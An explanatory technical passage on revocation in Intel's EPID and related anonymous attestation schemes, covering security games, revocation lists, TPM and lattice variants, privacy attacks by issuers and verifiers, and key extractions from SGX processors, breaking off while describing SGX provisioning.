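The film service therefore can't use the signature revocation list to find out how many decryption keys the thief collected before April. The same limitation protects the owner if the entry was a mistake, because past attestations stay unlinkable, whereas the private-key revocation list would make all of them linkable.

Brickell and Li's 2007 security proof assumes that everyone always has the current revocation list, so it does not cover a verifier using an old one. Verifiers therefore still need a reliable way to get updates.

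### What the scheme guarantees

In the pairing-based version, Brickell and Li define anonymity and unforgeability through two games between an adversary and a challenger, who plays the honest parties. The scheme is secure if no feasible adversary wins either game noticeably more often than by chance.

In the anonymity game, the adversary plays the issuer. It sets up the group and generates the issuing key. As often as it likes, it can admit new devices, obtain signatures from them using any signature revocation list it chooses, and demand a device's private key. It then picks a message and two devices whose keys it has not taken. The challenger chooses one of the two at random to sign the message and gives the adversary the signature. The adversary can make further requests before it guesses which device signed. The scheme is anonymous if the probability of a correct guess exceeds one half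 by only a negligible amount.

The rules forbid a few moves that would let the adversary win immediately. The adversary may not take either device's private key, even after seeing the signature, because it could then run the test for exposed secrets. The list it supplies when it requests the signature may not contain earlier signatures by either device, because a device on the list would refuse to sign. It also may not put the signature itself on a later list and ask both devices to sign again, because the one that refused would be the signer. The guarantee therefore covers devices whose secrets and signatures are on neither list.

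Within these limits, anonymity does not depend on the issuer's honesty. Brickell and Li's theorem assumes that the decisional Diffie-Hellman problem is hard in G₃. It also uses the random oracle model, which treats the hash function as if it returned an independent random value for every new input. Real hash functions only approximate this behavior, but proofs for signatures of this type commonly rely on the model.

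In the unforgeability game, the issuer is honest and the adversary is a thief. He can enrol devices of his own, collect signatures from honest devices, and extract private keys. He then submits a signature and the two revocation lists the challenger should check it against. Every key he controls must be on one of the lists, either as an exposed private key or through at least one signature made with it. He wins if the signature is still valid and he did not copy it from an honest device. This covers the thief with the media ripper, who has one signature on the list and a key nobody else has seen.

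The theorem for this game depends on the strong Diffie-Hellman assumption. Under this assumption, an attacker who is given g₂, g₂ᵞ, g₁ and the powers of g₁ with exponents γ, γ² and so on up to the q-th power of γ can't feasibly find a number x and the (x + γ)-th root of g₁. The value A in a device's certificate is a root of the same kind. If the assumption failed, an attacker might be able to make certificates for fresh secrets, and neither list would stop him, because he could make a new certificate whenever the manager listed an old one.

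### Revoking a device known from its enrolment

Both lists need something from the thief, either his secret or one of his signatures. Sometimes the manufacturer has neither but knows which device the thief broke open, for example because an investigator has found the damaged chip. In DAA the device's certificate would stay valid. Brickell and Li's 2007 version of EPID handles this case with a third kind of revocation, based on the issuer's records.

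As in DAA, each device joins by sending the issuer a tag computed on a base derived from the issuer's name. The issuer stores this tag under the device's identity, together with the proof that the tag contains the same secret as the certificate. To revoke the device, the issuer sends this record to the revocation manager, who checks the proof and adds the tag to a third list. From then on, every signer must prove that its own secret did not produce any tag on the list.

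If the issuer's name hashes to 2, the device with the secret 7 left the tag 2⁷ = 13 when it joined. The manager can publish 13 without knowing 7 or having a signature from the thief. The next time the thief tries to attest, a verifier sends him a list containing 13, and he can't prove that his secret gives a different power of 2.

Brickell and Li used their own method for these proofs. The signer picks a random x and publishes three numbers: the issuer's base raised to x, the listed tag raised to x, and the first of these numbers raised to its secret f. It then proves that it computed them correctly. The verifier accepts if the last two numbers differ. With x = 3, an honest device with the secret 5 publishes 2³ = 8, 13³ = 12 and 8⁵ = 16. The thief, whose secret is 7, would publish 8, 12 and 8⁷ = 12, and the verifier would reject his proof because the last two numbers are equal.

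This proof isn't zero-knowledge in general, because the numbers 8 and 16 form a new base and tag for the honest device that a verifier couldn't have computed. Brickell and Li acknowledge this, but show that the device stays anonymous under the decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption, as long as its secret is random and the listed exponent is either random or known to the verifier. The method suits the issuer's list because all the entries share one base, so the signer can reuse its first and third numbers for every entry.

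Brickell and Li also considered revocation for reasons other than theft. They suggested EPID for driving licences with a chip, which would prove to a restaurant that the licence is valid and the holder old enough, without letting the restaurant recognise a returning guest. An authority would mostly revoke such licences because they had expired or been withdrawn, while their chips were still intact. An intact chip can compare its own tag with the list and sign a statement that it isn't there, which the verifier can believe because the chip still follows its program. A thief with an extracted key would sign the same statement falsely, so the proof is still necessary for stolen keys.

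The pairing-based version has no issuer-based revocation. When a device joins, it sends C, in which the random y′ completely hides f, but it doesn't send a tag. The issuer can't reconstruct a tag later, so to revoke by enrolment it would have to collect one from each device at joining. It could then nominate any device for revocation, even without evidence of a theft.

### Can a TPM give these proofs?

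In TPM 2.0, the host uses a few simple commands to turn the chip's proof about its secret, f, into a full signature. For a non-revocation proof, the host needs Bᵢᶠ, the listed base Bᵢ raised to f. Camenisch and colleagues found that the original commands can provide this value only through a flaw that endangers the secret.

The chip takes part in a proof in two steps. First, the host sends it a group element g, and the chip picks a random r and returns gʳ. Then the host supplies a message, and the chip returns s = r + c × f, where c is the challenge. The host can now divide gˢ by gʳ to get gᶠ raised to the power c, and take the c-th root to get gᶠ.

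Suppose g = 4, f = 7 and r = 2. The chip returns 4² = 16. If the challenge is 3, it then returns 2 + 3 × 7 = 23, which is 1 modulo 11. Working modulo 23, the host divides 4¹ by 16 to get 6, then takes the cube root to get 8. This equals 4⁷, the value the host needs for the listed base 4.

Malicious software on the host can do the same with any element it likes. Cryptographers call a device that responds in this way a static Diffie-Hellman oracle. An attacker can feed each output back in as the next input to obtain g raised to f, f², f³ and so on, which makes f easier to compute. According to Camenisch and colleagues, a 256-bit curve of a type common in pairing schemes should offer 128 bits of security, but offers only 85 if the attacker has such an oracle. Computing f would still take about 2⁸⁵ steps, which is an enormous amount of computation.

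The oracle also threatens the anonymity of past signatures. Someone who takes over a host can find out whether its chip made an old signature by sending the chip that signature's base and checking whether the answer matches the signature's tag.

Li Xi and colleagues had earlier proposed a repair in which the chip would accept only elements for which the host could prove it already knew what the chip would return. That would close the oracle but rule out signature-based revocation, because the listed bases come from other people's signatures and a host can't know in advance what its own chip would return for them.

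Camenisch and colleagues instead propose that the chip accept only a text string, which it hashes to obtain the base. For an unlinkable signature, the device uses a new random string each time. The signature revocation list then contains the string and tag from each fraudulent signature, rather than the base and tag. To prove that its chip's key didn't make a listed signature, a host gives the chip the string from that signature, and the chip hashes it and contributes to the proof. The host still learns the chip's tag on that base, but it can't choose a base that would help it work out f. It also can't use the tag as a new base, because it would need a string that hashes to that tag.

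The proof is still Camenisch and Shoup's, with the host supplying the random exponent. The proposal requires small changes to existing commands and no new ones. When Camenisch and colleagues published it in 2017, the Trusted Computing Group had adopted some of the changes and was reviewing the rest. A list for such chips could not include signatures made on a random base without a string, as in Brickell and Li's pairing-based scheme, because the chip would have nothing to hash.

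The repair does not fully protect the anonymity of past signatures. An attacker who later takes over the host can give the chip the string from an old signature and compare the tags, as he could with the base before the repair. The scheme by Camenisch and colleagues prevents this only for signatures that carry no string, and its chips could not give non-revocation proofs against those signatures. A designer who uses the scheme must therefore choose between revoking keys by signature and keeping past attestations anonymous after an attacker takes over the host.

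## How does the cost of revocation grow with the length of the list?

Each signature on EPID's revocation list adds work to every later attestation by any device. Brickell and Li counted this work in exponentiations, each of which raises a group element to a large power. In their pairing-based version, a device needs four exponentiations to make a signature without non-revocation proofs, and the verifier needs three exponentiations and one pairing to check it. In 2010 they rated this 257-byte signature at 128 bits of security.

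A secret on the private-key revocation list costs the device nothing and the verifier one more exponentiation, to compute Bᶠ. A pair on the signature revocation list costs the device three and the verifier two, if they use Camenisch and Shoup's proof. Patrick Tsang and colleagues had batched such proofs in a scheme for blacklisting anonymous users who misbehave. With batching, a listed pair costs the device two exponentiations and the verifier one. The totals, leaving out the verifier's single pairing, are:

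| Entries on the signature list | Device | Device, batched | Verifier | Verifier, batched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 34 | 24 | 23 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 3,004 | 2,004 | 2,003 | 1,003 |
| 100,000 | 300,004 | 200,004 | 200,003 | 100,003 |

Without batching, a device does 8.5 times the work of a basic signature when the list has ten entries, 751 times at 1,000 entries and about 75,000 times at 100,000. These ratios are too high, because one of the four exponentiations in a basic signature takes place in the group that contains the pairing's outputs. According to *Accumulators and U-Prove Revocation* (2013), an exponentiation there can take four or five times as much work as one in G₁. At that rate, a basic signature takes as much work as seven or eight exponentiations in G₁, and the ratios fall by about half.

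Suppose an exponentiation takes a millisecond. A customer of the film service then waits three seconds for the proofs about 1,000 entries, or five minutes for the proofs about 100,000. For 100,000 entries, the service also spends more than three minutes of computing time on each customer. Checking a private-key list of 100,000 secrets would take the service half as long and require no work from the customer's device. If a listed thief's secret later becomes public, the manager can therefore save every device some work by moving the entry from the signature list to the private-key list.

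The messages also grow with the list. Each listed pair takes up about 64 bytes, and each separate proof contains one group element, a challenge and two answers, or about 130 bytes in total. With 100,000 entries, the service would send each customer a 6.4-megabyte list and get back 13 megabytes of proofs.

### Will the list stay short?

Brickell and Li admit that their method "seems expensive" and call the scheme efficient only if the revocation list is small. They expect it to stay small because a manager revokes a key only after somebody has extracted it from a chip. If the hardware protects the keys properly, an attacker has to physically attack each chip separately to extract its key.

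Revocation lists for identity cards, where this restriction doesn't apply, can be long. *Fast Revocation of Attribute-Based Credentials for Both Users and Verifiers* (Lueks, Alpár and colleagues) reports that Belgium's list of revoked electronic identity cards had more than 375,000 entries, in a country of just over 10 million citizens. Under EPID, a list of that length would add more than 1.1 million exponentiations to every signature. But identity cards can be revoked because they were lost or stolen, which is no reason to revoke an EPID key.

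The argument from rarity assumes the attack is physical. If a flaw let software read the keys, one program could extract them from every machine it reached. The signature list can also grow faster than the number of stolen keys. Suppose a thief makes fifty signatures before anyone catches him, and the film service finds evidence against all fifty. The revocation manager can't tell that they came from one key, because random bases make them unlinkable, so he has to list all fifty or risk missing a second thief. If he lists them all, every honest device has to make fifty proofs because of one broken chip.

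### Replacing every key

An issuer can always empty the lists by cancelling every key in the group and making each device apply for a new one. Jeudy and Sanders (2026), in *Lattice EPID with Efficient Revocation*, consider this too cumbersome for routine use but reasonable in an emergency, for example if the issuer's secret key leaks. The amount of work then depends on the size of the group instead of the length of the lists, so revoking a single stolen key this way may require a million devices to rejoin.

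New keys, like expiring DAA certificates, shut out the thief only if the issuer knows which chip he broke open or if joining requires another secret that he didn't extract.

### Accumulators

An accumulator is a single number that represents a whole set. Each member holds a second number, called a witness, which it uses to prove that it belongs to the set. The proof stays the same size however many members the set has.

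Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya published a design for revoking anonymous credentials this way in 2002. An authority multiplies two secret primes to get a modulus and assigns each device a prime of its own. To compute the accumulator, it raises a public number to the product of all the devices' primes and takes the remainder on division by the modulus. Suppose the modulus is 55, the public number is 2, and three devices have the primes 3, 7 and 13. The accumulator is then the remainder of 2 to the power 3 × 7 × 13, which is 52. The first device's witness is calculated the same way but leaves out the device's own prime, so it is the remainder of 2 to the power 7 × 13, which is 13. Raising this witness to the device's prime gives 13³, which has remainder 52 and so matches the accumulator. When the device attests, it proves in zero knowledge that it knows a prime and a witness that fit the accumulator,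 without revealing either.

To revoke the device with the prime 7, the authority replaces 52 with its seventh root, 28. The first device must then update its witness. Since 7 − 2 × 3 = 1, it multiplies the old witness, 13, by 28⁻², which is 4. The new witness is 52, and 52³ leaves a remainder of 28, as required. The revoked device would need a seventh root of 28, which nobody can feasibly compute for a realistic modulus without knowing the two secret primes.

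Devices do some work after each revocation, but their signatures stay short. However, the authority has to know which device to remove, as Jeudy and Sanders explain. The film service has only the thief's anonymous signature, and finding his prime from that would require the ability to open signatures.

An authority can instead accumulate the revoked devices' numbers and have every other device prove that its number is not in the set. *Accumulators and U-Prove Revocation* uses such proofs to blacklist tokens in U-Prove, Microsoft's system for private credentials. This doesn't help the film service either, because the authority must still know which number to add.

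Systems that use accumulators can also let outsiders track how many credentials an issuer revokes. AnonCreds, a format for anonymous digital credentials, uses an accumulator to check revocation. According to *CRSet* (2025), AnonCreds also publishes what amounts to a string of bits in which a one marks each revoked credential.

### Tokens that last for one epoch

Lueks and colleagues wanted a scheme that would run on smart cards, which are too slow for long lists of proofs. They divide time into short periods called epochs and compute the base by hashing the epoch and the verifier's name, which is much like using a DAA basename that includes the date.

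A revocation authority holds the secrets of all revoked devices. Suppose that "film service, Tuesday" hashes to the base 4 and that one revoked device's secret is 7. The authority computes the tag 4⁷ mod 23 = 8 and sends it to the film service, which refuses any device that shows this tag on Tuesday. On Wednesday the base is 3, so the authority sends 3⁷ mod 23 = 2. The service can look up each tag in a table, which takes about as long for 100,000 entries as for ten.

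The service never learns the number 7, so it can't search its old records for the thief's signatures, as it could with a private-key revocation list. The authority also re-sorts the tags in each epoch so that verifiers can't track a device by its position in the list.

Most of the work moves to the authority, which must compute a separate list for every verifier in every epoch. With 100,000 revoked devices, 1,000 verifiers and one-day epochs, that is 100 million exponentiations a day. Each device computes only one tag per attestation and fetches no updates.

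In exchange, each device loses unlinkability at the same verifier within an epoch. This may matter little if the epochs are short, but the scheme also requires somebody to know the secret of each device to be revoked. The owner of a lost card can supply the secret, but a thief who has extracted a key will not. Lueks and colleagues therefore provide for an escrow agent that chooses every device's secret and keeps a copy. When a verifier sends the agent a fraudulent tag, the agent tries each secret until it finds the match.

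This amounts to a power to open signatures. Lueks and colleagues acknowledge that the agent could link the actions of people whose credentials have not been revoked.

### A cheaper proof

EPID's own method needs no such agent, which is a good reason to keep it and make its proofs more efficient. Sanders did this in a 2022 scheme that uses a function by Yevgeniy Dodis and Aleksandr Yampolskiy. For a secret f and an input x, the function returns g^(1/(f + x)), and people who don't know f can't distinguish its outputs from random group elements. The scheme requires a stronger assumption than decisional Diffie-Hellman. It also depends on groups in which discrete logarithms are hard to compute, and Jeudy and Sanders see no way to adapt the technique to lattices, the mathematical structures behind many schemes designed to resist quantum computers.

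### The price of resisting quantum computers

A sufficiently large quantum computer could compute discrete logarithms. Anyone who had one could extract f from a recorded pair (B, K), link the device's past signatures, and forge new attestations. Cryptographers have therefore been looking for versions of EPID that don't depend on discrete logarithms.

*Post-Quantum EPID Signatures from Symmetric Primitives* (Boneh, Eskandarian and Fisch, 2018) presented the first post-quantum EPID scheme built from simple components such as hash functions. Jeudy and Sanders estimated its signatures at about 200 megabytes. The signatures could shrink to a few megabytes, but only if all devices updated their keys whenever a new device joined.

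*A Lattice-based Enhanced Privacy ID* (EL Kassem, Fiolhais and colleagues, 2019) reports tests of a lattice scheme on a fast desktop processor. With no revoked devices, a signature was 836 megabytes and took the signer 361 seconds to make. With 1,000 entries on the signature revocation list, these figures rose to 854 megabytes and 374 seconds.

Revocation accounts for only a small part of that total, about 18 kilobytes per entry. The rest comes mainly from proving membership of the group. EL Kassem and colleagues conclude that the list would meaningfully affect computing time only if it had millions of entries, but their timings suggest a lower number. Signing took three seconds longer with 1,000 entries than with 100, and at that rate about 110,000 entries would double the signing time for an empty list.

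Jeudy and Sanders compare their own lattice scheme with this one and with a hash-based scheme that Chen and co-authors published in 2024:

| Scheme | Signature with 1,000 entries | Time to sign |
|---|---|---|
| Lattices, 2019 | about 850 MB | 374 seconds |
| Hash functions, 2024 | 11.8 MB | close to 90 seconds |
| Lattices, Jeudy and Sanders | 5.3 MB | no measurement |

The new scheme's signature is about 160 times smaller than the 2019 scheme's, but most of this gain comes from a better proof of membership. The signature has a fixed part of about 118 kilobytes and reaches 170 kilobytes with ten entries on the list, so each entry adds about 5.2 kilobytes. The 2019 scheme adds 18 kilobytes per entry, between three and four times as much, though the two schemes use different parameters. A separate proof on an elliptic curve takes 130 bytes, about 40 times less than an entry in the new scheme.

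### One proof for the whole list

In both lattice schemes, a tag has the form a × s + e, where a is public, s is the device's secret and e is a small random error. The error keeps an observer from dividing by a to find s. The real schemes use polynomials with hundreds of coefficients or more, but single numbers modulo 10,000 are enough to show how the test works. Suppose the thief's secret is 7 and the list contains a = 1,234 with the tag 1,234 × 7 + 1 = 8,639.

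If a signer multiplied its secret by 1,234, added a new error and published the result, that result would be nearly the same every time, so verifiers could link its signatures. Verifiers could also link signatures in EPID if it lacked the random exponent. To prevent this linking, the signer in the 2019 scheme multiplies each entry by a secret random value and proves in zero knowledge that it did so correctly. The proof has to cover several new secrets for every entry.

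Jeudy and Sanders move almost all of this out of the zero-knowledge proof:

1. The device creates a fresh key pair for Falcon, a lattice-based signature scheme. With the private key, it can write any number u as x₁ + x₂ × h, where h is the public key and both x₁ and x₂ are small.
2. It publishes t = h × s + e′, where e′ is another small error, and proves in zero knowledge that t contains its certified secret.
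3. For each entry, a public hash function supplies a small multiplier. The device multiplies a by it to get u, finds x₁ and x₂, and sends x₂.
4. The verifier computes u for itself and checks that x₁ and x₂ are small. It then multiplies t by x₂, multiplies the listed tag by the same public multiplier, and rejects the signer if the two results are close.

If the multiplier is 2, then u = 2,468 and the listed tag becomes 7,278. If h = 7,489, the device can use x₂ = 3 and x₁ = 1, because 3 × 7,489 + 1 leaves a remainder of 2,468. With an error of 1, the thief's t is 2,424, and three times this is 7,272, which is 6 away from 7,278. An honest device with the secret 5 has t = 7,446. Three times this leaves a remainder of 2,338, which is 4,940 away from 7,278, so the verifier accepts the device.

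The zero-knowledge proof stays the same size however long the list is, because it covers only one value of t. The signature still grows, because the device sends a new x₂ for every entry, but these are small numbers, which compress well. The device can't hand over its Falcon private key instead, because the verifier could then choose u = 1 and recover the secret with only a small error added.

Jeudy and Sanders left implementing the full system for future work. They expect it to run faster than the hash-based schemes, since other researchers have shown its main components to be efficient and each entry requires only one more Falcon signature. That is reasonable for a desktop processor, but they give no timings for desktop processors or for the small protected chips that would hold the keys.

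## Can a revocation list expose or exclude honest devices?

EPID is meant to ensure that an honest device stays anonymous and that verifiers keep accepting it. Both depend on what the revocation manager puts on the signature revocation list, because every device has to respond to every entry. The device can confirm from the manager's signature who wrote the list, but it can't check the entries, because an entry such as (4, 8) is only part of a signature. It leaves out the message, the disguised certificate and the proof that a group member made the tag.

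Jeudy and Sanders note that listing complete signatures would solve this in theory, but that devices could hardly verify all of them every time they sign. In Brickell and Li's pairing-based scheme, using complete signatures would at least double the device's work for each entry and make each entry about four times as long.

A manager can therefore list pairs that no device ever produced. If he picks them at random, they will almost certainly not match any device's secret, but every device must still give a proof for each pair. Pairs that he builds from a device's real signatures can do more harm.

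### Lists written by an adversary

Sanders and Traoré criticised EPID's original security model in 2021 because it relies on a trusted party to manage the revocation list. In Brickell and Li's anonymity game, the adversary chooses the list but has to build it from the challenger's signatures or its own, so the proof doesn't cover any other kind of entry. This is a serious restriction if the film service wants to keep its own list instead of relying on a central manager, because customers would then have to trust the film service too.

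Sanders and Traoré's stronger model lets the adversary write whatever it likes on the list. Jeudy and Sanders adopt it for their lattice scheme, where the anonymity game runs as follows:

1. The adversary holds the issuer's key and admits honest devices to the group.
2. It submits a message and a list of its own making. The challenger picks a random device that the list doesn't revoke and returns that device's signature. The adversary can repeat this as often as it likes.
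3. It names two of the signatures it has received. The challenger chooses one of the two devices behind them and has it sign again.
4. The adversary guesses which device signed. Before it guesses, it may request more signatures, using lists that contain pieces of the new one.

Sanders and Traoré also gave a construction for this model, but it uses a kind of group whose security a quantum computer would break. Jeudy and Sanders say their own scheme is the only post-quantum one with a proof of security against malicious lists.

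The older scheme may still be secure despite the gap in its proof. If a device uses Camenisch and Shoup's proof, an invented pair seems to reveal only whether it matches the device's secret, because the published number D is random for every pair that doesn't match. The device must first check that both numbers in the pair belong to the right group.

A malformed entry could do much more damage in a careless lattice design. In the small example of Jeudy and Sanders's scheme, the device with the secret 7 gave an answer that led to 7,272, which is 6 less than the doubled tag, 7,278. The difference equals 7 + 2 − 3, where 7 is the secret and the 2 and 3 come from small random errors. Anyone who sees this difference learns something about the secret, so a device must never answer a list that contains its own tag.

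Now suppose this device is honest. A malicious verifier takes its tag, 8,639, adds 1,000, and lists 9,639. If the device only looks for tags close to its own, it won't recognise this one and will answer. Doubling the listed tag gives 9,278, which is 2,006 away from 7,272. The verifier subtracts 2,000, twice what he added, and is left with the 6.

Jeudy and Sanders prevent this by making the device ignore the listed tag when it decides whether to sign. In their scheme, the public number a in each tag is the hash of a string, which is also on the list. The device refuses to sign if it has used a listed string before, whatever tag the verifier has put beside that string.

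### Framing an honest device

This defence would create a new danger if the strings were just random. A thief could copy a string from an honest device's signature into his own signature, use that signature to commit fraud, and wait for an honest manager to add it to the revocation list. The honest device would then detect its string on the list and stop signing until the entry was removed.

A scheme is non-frameable if nobody can make a valid signature that, once on the revocation list, revokes an honest device that didn't make it. Chen and co-authors identified the need for this property in their 2024 hash-based scheme. Unforgeability alone doesn't provide it, because an attacker who wants to exclude a device needs only the fragment that goes on the list and can make the rest of the signature with his own key. In Jeudy and Sanders's test for non-frameability, the attacker even holds the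 issuer's key.

Their solution puts a random seed in the string, along with a number computed from the seed and the device's secret. Each signature must include a proof that the signer computed this number correctly. The device can recognise its own strings by repeating the calculation, so it doesn't have to store them, and a thief who copies a string can't produce the proof. This adds one number to each signature, however long the list is.

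In Brickell and Li's scheme, the fragment is easy to forge. Anyone who has seen (4, 8) can square both numbers to get (16, 18). No device produced this pair, but because 16⁷ is 18, listing it would revoke the device with the secret 7, just as listing (4, 8) would. To pass the pair off as part of a valid signature, however, the forger would have to prove that he knows the exponent 7. The manager therefore protects the honest device by verifying a complete signature before he lists its fragment.

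That protection fails if the manager is dishonest. Jeudy and Sanders acknowledge that non-frameability does not protect against a malicious verifier with its own revocation list, which can exclude a device by adding one of that device's genuine signatures to the list.

### Watching who stops answering

A manager can also use a genuine signature to find out who made it. Suppose the film service wants to know who bought a certain film, and the signature from that purchase contains (4, 8). The service persuades the manager to add the pair to the revocation list, although there was no fraud. The bank, which knows its customers by name, sends the new list to each customer who logs in. If one customer's device stops answering, that customer probably bought the film.

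According to Brickell and Li, EPID's defence is that the owner of a listed device will know that somebody has revoked it or is tracing it. The device can then decline to sign, and the verifier can't tell whether it ever belonged to the group.

This defence works for a stranger who contacts the film service once, but not at the bank, which knows the customer's name and has accepted the same device every day for a year. The bank has no reason to think that the device was never a member, so if the device stays silent, the bank can infer that it made the listed signature. The owner also loses access to the bank, and can contest the entry only by admitting that the device made that signature.

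Neither security model covers this use of the list. Brickell and Li do not let the adversary list the signature it is trying to attribute. Sanders and Traoré's model allows such lists, but the challenger signs only with devices the list does not revoke, so the adversary never sees a refusal. Both exclusions are reasonable in a definition, because no scheme could let a device refuse to sign and also hide that it refused.

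Probing is still a weaker power than opening. A manager who can open signatures can secretly identify the maker of any old signature, whereas a prober has to wait for the device to come back, and the device can detect the attempt. But the device may not be able to tell which of its signatures prompted the probe. If the manager lists (16, 18) instead of (4, 8), the device detects the match but can't find the pair among its past purchases.

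A single published list for all verifiers would make probing harder to hide. If every verifier keeps its own list, as Jeudy and Sanders want to allow, the bank can add (4, 8) for one customer and remove it a minute later. The danger would be greatest if an opponent, such as a rival state under a treaty, managed the list.

### Does the issuer know the secrets?

Brickell and Li claim that nobody can trace an unlisted device, assuming that "nobody besides the platform knows the platform's private key". To ensure this, the device chooses a secret value f during the join protocol and hides it from the issuer. Jeudy and Sanders find it unclear how anyone would fill a private-key revocation list in practice, since only the device could supply its own key.

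In its developer documentation for EPID, Intel describes a second way to enrol devices. Instead of running the join protocol, an issuer can generate the members' private keys itself, which Intel calls bulk provisioning. This is convenient in a factory, where the manufacturer can load a finished key into each chip on the production line. But the issuer then knows every f, at least briefly.

An issuer that keeps copies of the devices' secrets can identify which device made a signature. Given the pair (3, 2), it raises 3 to each secret in its database until it gets 2, and finds that the device with the secret 7 signed. At a millisecond per exponentiation, searching a group of a million devices would take about 17 minutes. The issuer could also put any customer on the private-key revocation list. Brickell and Li had ruled this out on the ground that the issuer doesn't know the keys. Signatures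 look the same whether or not the issuer deleted its copies, so a customer can't use them to check.

### Names and keys that identify a device

Details outside the core of the scheme can identify a device even when it chooses its own secret. Smyth and colleagues found such a flaw in the original DAA scheme. If a verifier uses the same name as the issuer, a TPM that signs under that name sends the verifier the same tag it sent the issuer when it joined. Suppose the name hashes to 2. The device with the secret 7 sends the tag 13 when it joins, and the issuer knows which TPM it is at that point. The device sends 13 again when it attests.

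Smyth and colleagues argue that this could easily happen without anyone intending it, because a company that registers customers and then serves them has no obvious reason to use two names. Signatures on random bases do not have this problem. Their fix puts a 0 before the name when a device joins and a 1 when it signs, so that the hashes differ, and it changes only the host's software.

Smyth, Ryan and Chen (2015), in *Formal analysis of privacy in Direct Anonymous Attestation schemes*, add that an eavesdropper can exploit the flaw without controlling either party. They also use an automated tool to show that the repaired scheme keeps signers private. The tool treats encryption, hashing and the other components as perfect, and they acknowledge that such a result does not rule out real attacks.

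Services that ask a device to sign under the same name could link its visits, and DAA gives the device no way to tell which services share a name. Smyth and colleagues suggest building each name from details that the host can check, such as the verifier's identity, the application and an expiry date.

Another attack uses the issuer's public key. In DAA, the issuer uses a long-term key to certify the shorter-term keys with which it issues certificates. Rudolph pointed out that a dishonest issuer could use a different shorter-term key for each TPM. A verifier needs the matching public key to check a signature, so that key would identify the device.

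Leung, Chen and Mitchell (2007), in *On a Possible Privacy Flaw in Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA)*, reply that such an attack is unlikely in typical use. To track 100,000 devices, the issuer would need 100,000 keys and have to distribute them to every verifier helping it. A verifier that took the keys from a directory might have to try all of them on each signature. Any honest verifier would also notice that one issuer was using an extraordinary number of keys.

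The reply is convincing about mass surveillance but not about the tracking of one chosen person, as Leung and colleagues concede. An issuer can track someone with only two keys, one for that person and one for everybody else, and the person's device can't detect this. Leung and colleagues propose that an independent auditor count the devices that have joined under each key, so that a device can check whether it shares its key with a thousand others or only three. An EPID issuer could single out a device in the same way, because it assigns devices to groups.

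A dishonest issuer could also try to mark the certificate. The number A in a DAA certificate should belong to a particular subgroup. If the issuer multiplied A by a number from outside that subgroup, the mark would remain after the host disguised A, and a colluding verifier could look for it. When a device joins, the issuer therefore has to prove that it computed A correctly.

### Anonymity in Intel's processors

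Software Guard Extensions (SGX) is a feature of Intel processors that runs programs in protected areas of memory called enclaves. Intel used EPID to let these programs attest to remote parties. Intel's own quoting enclave held the processor's EPID key and signed for the other enclaves.

Swami (2017), in *Intel SGX Remote Attestation is not sufficient*, examined how this worked and reported "largely negative" results about anonymity. Processors ran the join protocol, but each one also encrypted its EPID private key and uploaded it to Intel as a backup. The encryption depended on two keys built into the processor. Intel kept a copy of one and said it didn't keep the other. Swami could not establish whether the processor generated the second key or Intel injected it, so he advises people, as a precaution, to assume that Intel knows every EPID private key. He found no evidence that Intel had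 decrypted any backup.

He also objects that a processor identified itself with a permanent number when it joined. This is less serious, because a TPM also identifies itself to the issuer in DAA, and its later signatures are still supposed to be anonymous.

His claim that SGX signatures were never unlinkable is doubtful. He points out that the first 128 bits of the basename always identified the service requesting the attestation. But if the remaining bits are random each time, the base still changes with every signature, and the tags remain unlinkable. The fixed part then identifies the service but not the processor.

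The most important finding is that the quoting enclave encrypted each signature so that only Intel's attestation service could decrypt and check it. A film service using SGX therefore had to send every attestation to Intel and trust the reply. Intel could count each service's attestations, and could have vouched for a false one if it chose to or if a government compelled it. DAA's designers had set out to remove this kind of intermediary. Encrypting signatures to Intel doesn't by itself identify a processor, but because Intel could read every signature, it could have named every signer if it also had the private keys.

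A year later, *CacheQuote* (Dall, De Micheli and colleagues, 2018) showed that Intel might not have needed the backups. Each EPID signature contains an answer of the form s = r + c × f, where the random number r hides the secret f. The researchers could learn roughly how long r was by observing the processor's memory cache while the quoting enclave signed. The length of r in one signature reveals little about f, but with 10,600 signatures they could calculate f. Checking the observations by hand reduced the number of signatures needed to fewer than 7,500.

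Someone who learns the secret f can test whether a recorded signature came from the processor that holds it, which breaks unlinkability. They can't forge attestations, because f is only part of the private key. Dall and colleagues could not carry out the full attack, because they needed the value s from each signature and only Intel could decrypt it. The encryption protected customers from outsiders, but not from Intel or anyone who broke into its attestation service. Such an attacker would also have needed cache measurements from the customer's own machine, taken over thousands of signatures, so the attack threatens selected targets more than customers in general.

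### Chips that leak their identity on purpose

All these schemes assume that the chip follows the protocol. A manufacturer, or someone who tampers with the design, could make a chip that encodes its serial number in the numbers it is supposed to choose at random. Its signatures would be valid and would look random to anyone who didn't know the code. The chip could leak its private key in the same way, and whoever received the key could frame the owner by signing false messages.

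Testing the chip from outside won't reliably expose this, because a well-encoded number looks like a random one. One remedy is to split the signing key between the chip and its host. This protects against a subverted chip as long as the host is honest and keeps its share secret.

Subversion-resilient EPID instead places a separate component, the sanitiser, between the chip and the outside world. The sanitiser refreshes the randomness in everything the chip sends, both when it joins and when it signs, which removes any hidden serial number. Refreshing would also invalidate an ordinary zero-knowledge proof, because the proof fits only the values for which the chip made it. The scheme therefore uses malleable proofs, which the sanitiser can turn into fresh, valid proofs without knowing the chip's secret.

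Since the sanitiser holds no secrets, an attacker who reads its memory gains nothing. The owner can also connect several sanitisers from different suppliers in a row, and only one of them needs a good source of random numbers. But sanitisers can't protect a device from an issuer that generated f and kept a copy. Verifiers must still be able to test whether a sanitised signature was made with f, so that they can reject it if f appears on the private-key revocation list, and an issuer that knows f can run the same test at any time.

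## What happened when keys were extracted from Intel processors?

Researchers have extracted EPID keys from Intel processors several times since 2018. In the best-known cases, they used only software. Intel's main remedy was to give new keys, in new groups, to machines that had installed a security update. Owners who did not update kept their old keys, and Intel let each service decide whether to accept those keys.

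### How a processor got its key and used it

Intel's *A Cost-Effective Foundation for End-to-End IoT Security* reports more than 2.5 billion EPID credentials across the company's security products since 2008. The published key extractions involve one of these products, SGX.

An SGX processor obtained its EPID key from Intel over the internet. Anati (2016), in *TEE*, a slide presentation for Intel, describes the steps:

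1. Each processor has a provisioning key of its own. An Intel enclave uses this key to sign a certificate for the processor.
2. Another Intel enclave, the provisioning enclave, sends the certificate to Intel's provisioning server, which learns from it which processor is applying.
3. The provisioning enclave runs EPID's join protocol with the server, after which the processor has a private key in one of Intel's groups.
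4. The quoting enclave uses this private key to sign attestations, which Intel calls quotes.

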